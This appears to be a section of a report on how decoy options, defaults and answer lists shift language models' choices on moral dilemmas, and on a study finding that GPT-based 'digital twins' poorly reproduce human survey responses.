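### Tests of moral choices

Two 2026 studies show that a model's answers to questions about morals or values depend on the options listed, but neither isolates the effect of a decoy. Choi and colleagues used dilemmas based on film plots. When the number of options rose from two to four, the share of choices that reflected freedom fell by 0.8 percentage points among people and by 4.4 to 7.5 points among seven leading models. The added options were serious proposals, so the models' shift may be a reasonable response to better alternatives. But a committee that extends its list could make an AI adviser's priorities less like the public's.

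Models may use an extra answer differently from people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models which of two patients should receive a scarce treatment when one patient's own behavior may have contributed to the illness. The models could also answer that the choice should be random, and they usually did, whereas most people favored the less culpable patient. Wording also mattered, as models and people disagreed more about whether the other patient was "at fault" for missing the treatment than about whether that patient was "responsible".

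Removing an unpopular answer can also change the odds between the remaining ones. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a model might give 84 percent to "very important" and 7 percent to "not very important". Without it, the model might give them 75 and 15 percent. The odds between the two would fall from 12:1 to 5:1, even though the model had given the removed answer very little weight.

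*Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested models on dilemmas about honesty. It acknowledges that a third option could change their preferences but leaves the question open. No published experiment appears to have added a dominated option to a moral dilemma to see how current models respond. An auditor could run one with Hao and Lewis's rescue plans, moving the decoy from A to B. The plans would need new numbers and a new story, because a model may have seen the originals in its training data.

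### Simulated respondents

Recruiting 780 people takes time and money, so a committee may want to have an AI imitate them instead. To test how well this works, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They then asked the people and their twins the same new questions.

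In one experiment, 501 people and their twins chose among printers, televisions and phone plans. The researchers wrote the options for the study, so the model could not have seen them before.

| Change to the list | Effect on people | Effect on their twins |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a decoy | More chose the target | No reliable effect; estimate in the opposite direction |
| Putting an option in the middle | No reliable effect overall | Fewer chose it |

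People who took longer to choose showed a compromise effect, but their twins did not. A committee that relied on the twins would have missed the decoy's effect on people and concluded that people are less likely to choose an option when it is in the middle.

Twins can also show an effect that the people they imitate don't. Using Johnson and Goldstein's original organ donation question, Peng and colleagues found no reliable default effect among 600 people but a strong one among their twins. When donation was the default, 61 percent of people and 88 percent of twins agreed to donate. On a green energy question that the researchers had slightly altered, the default influenced people but had no reliable effect on twins. This is probably because the model had learned the published result of the organ donation experiment.

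Adding more twins wouldn't solve the problem. Across all the study's questions, the twins' average answer was about as far from the true human average as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. The twins also varied less than people on 154 of 164 measures, so they could understate how much the public disagrees. Twins based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall.

Simulated respondents therefore can't replace a trial with people. But an auditor can use them to find ambiguous wording or a missing figure before anyone recruits participants. Newer models may imitate people better, but a committee could only check that by testing the same lists on real people.
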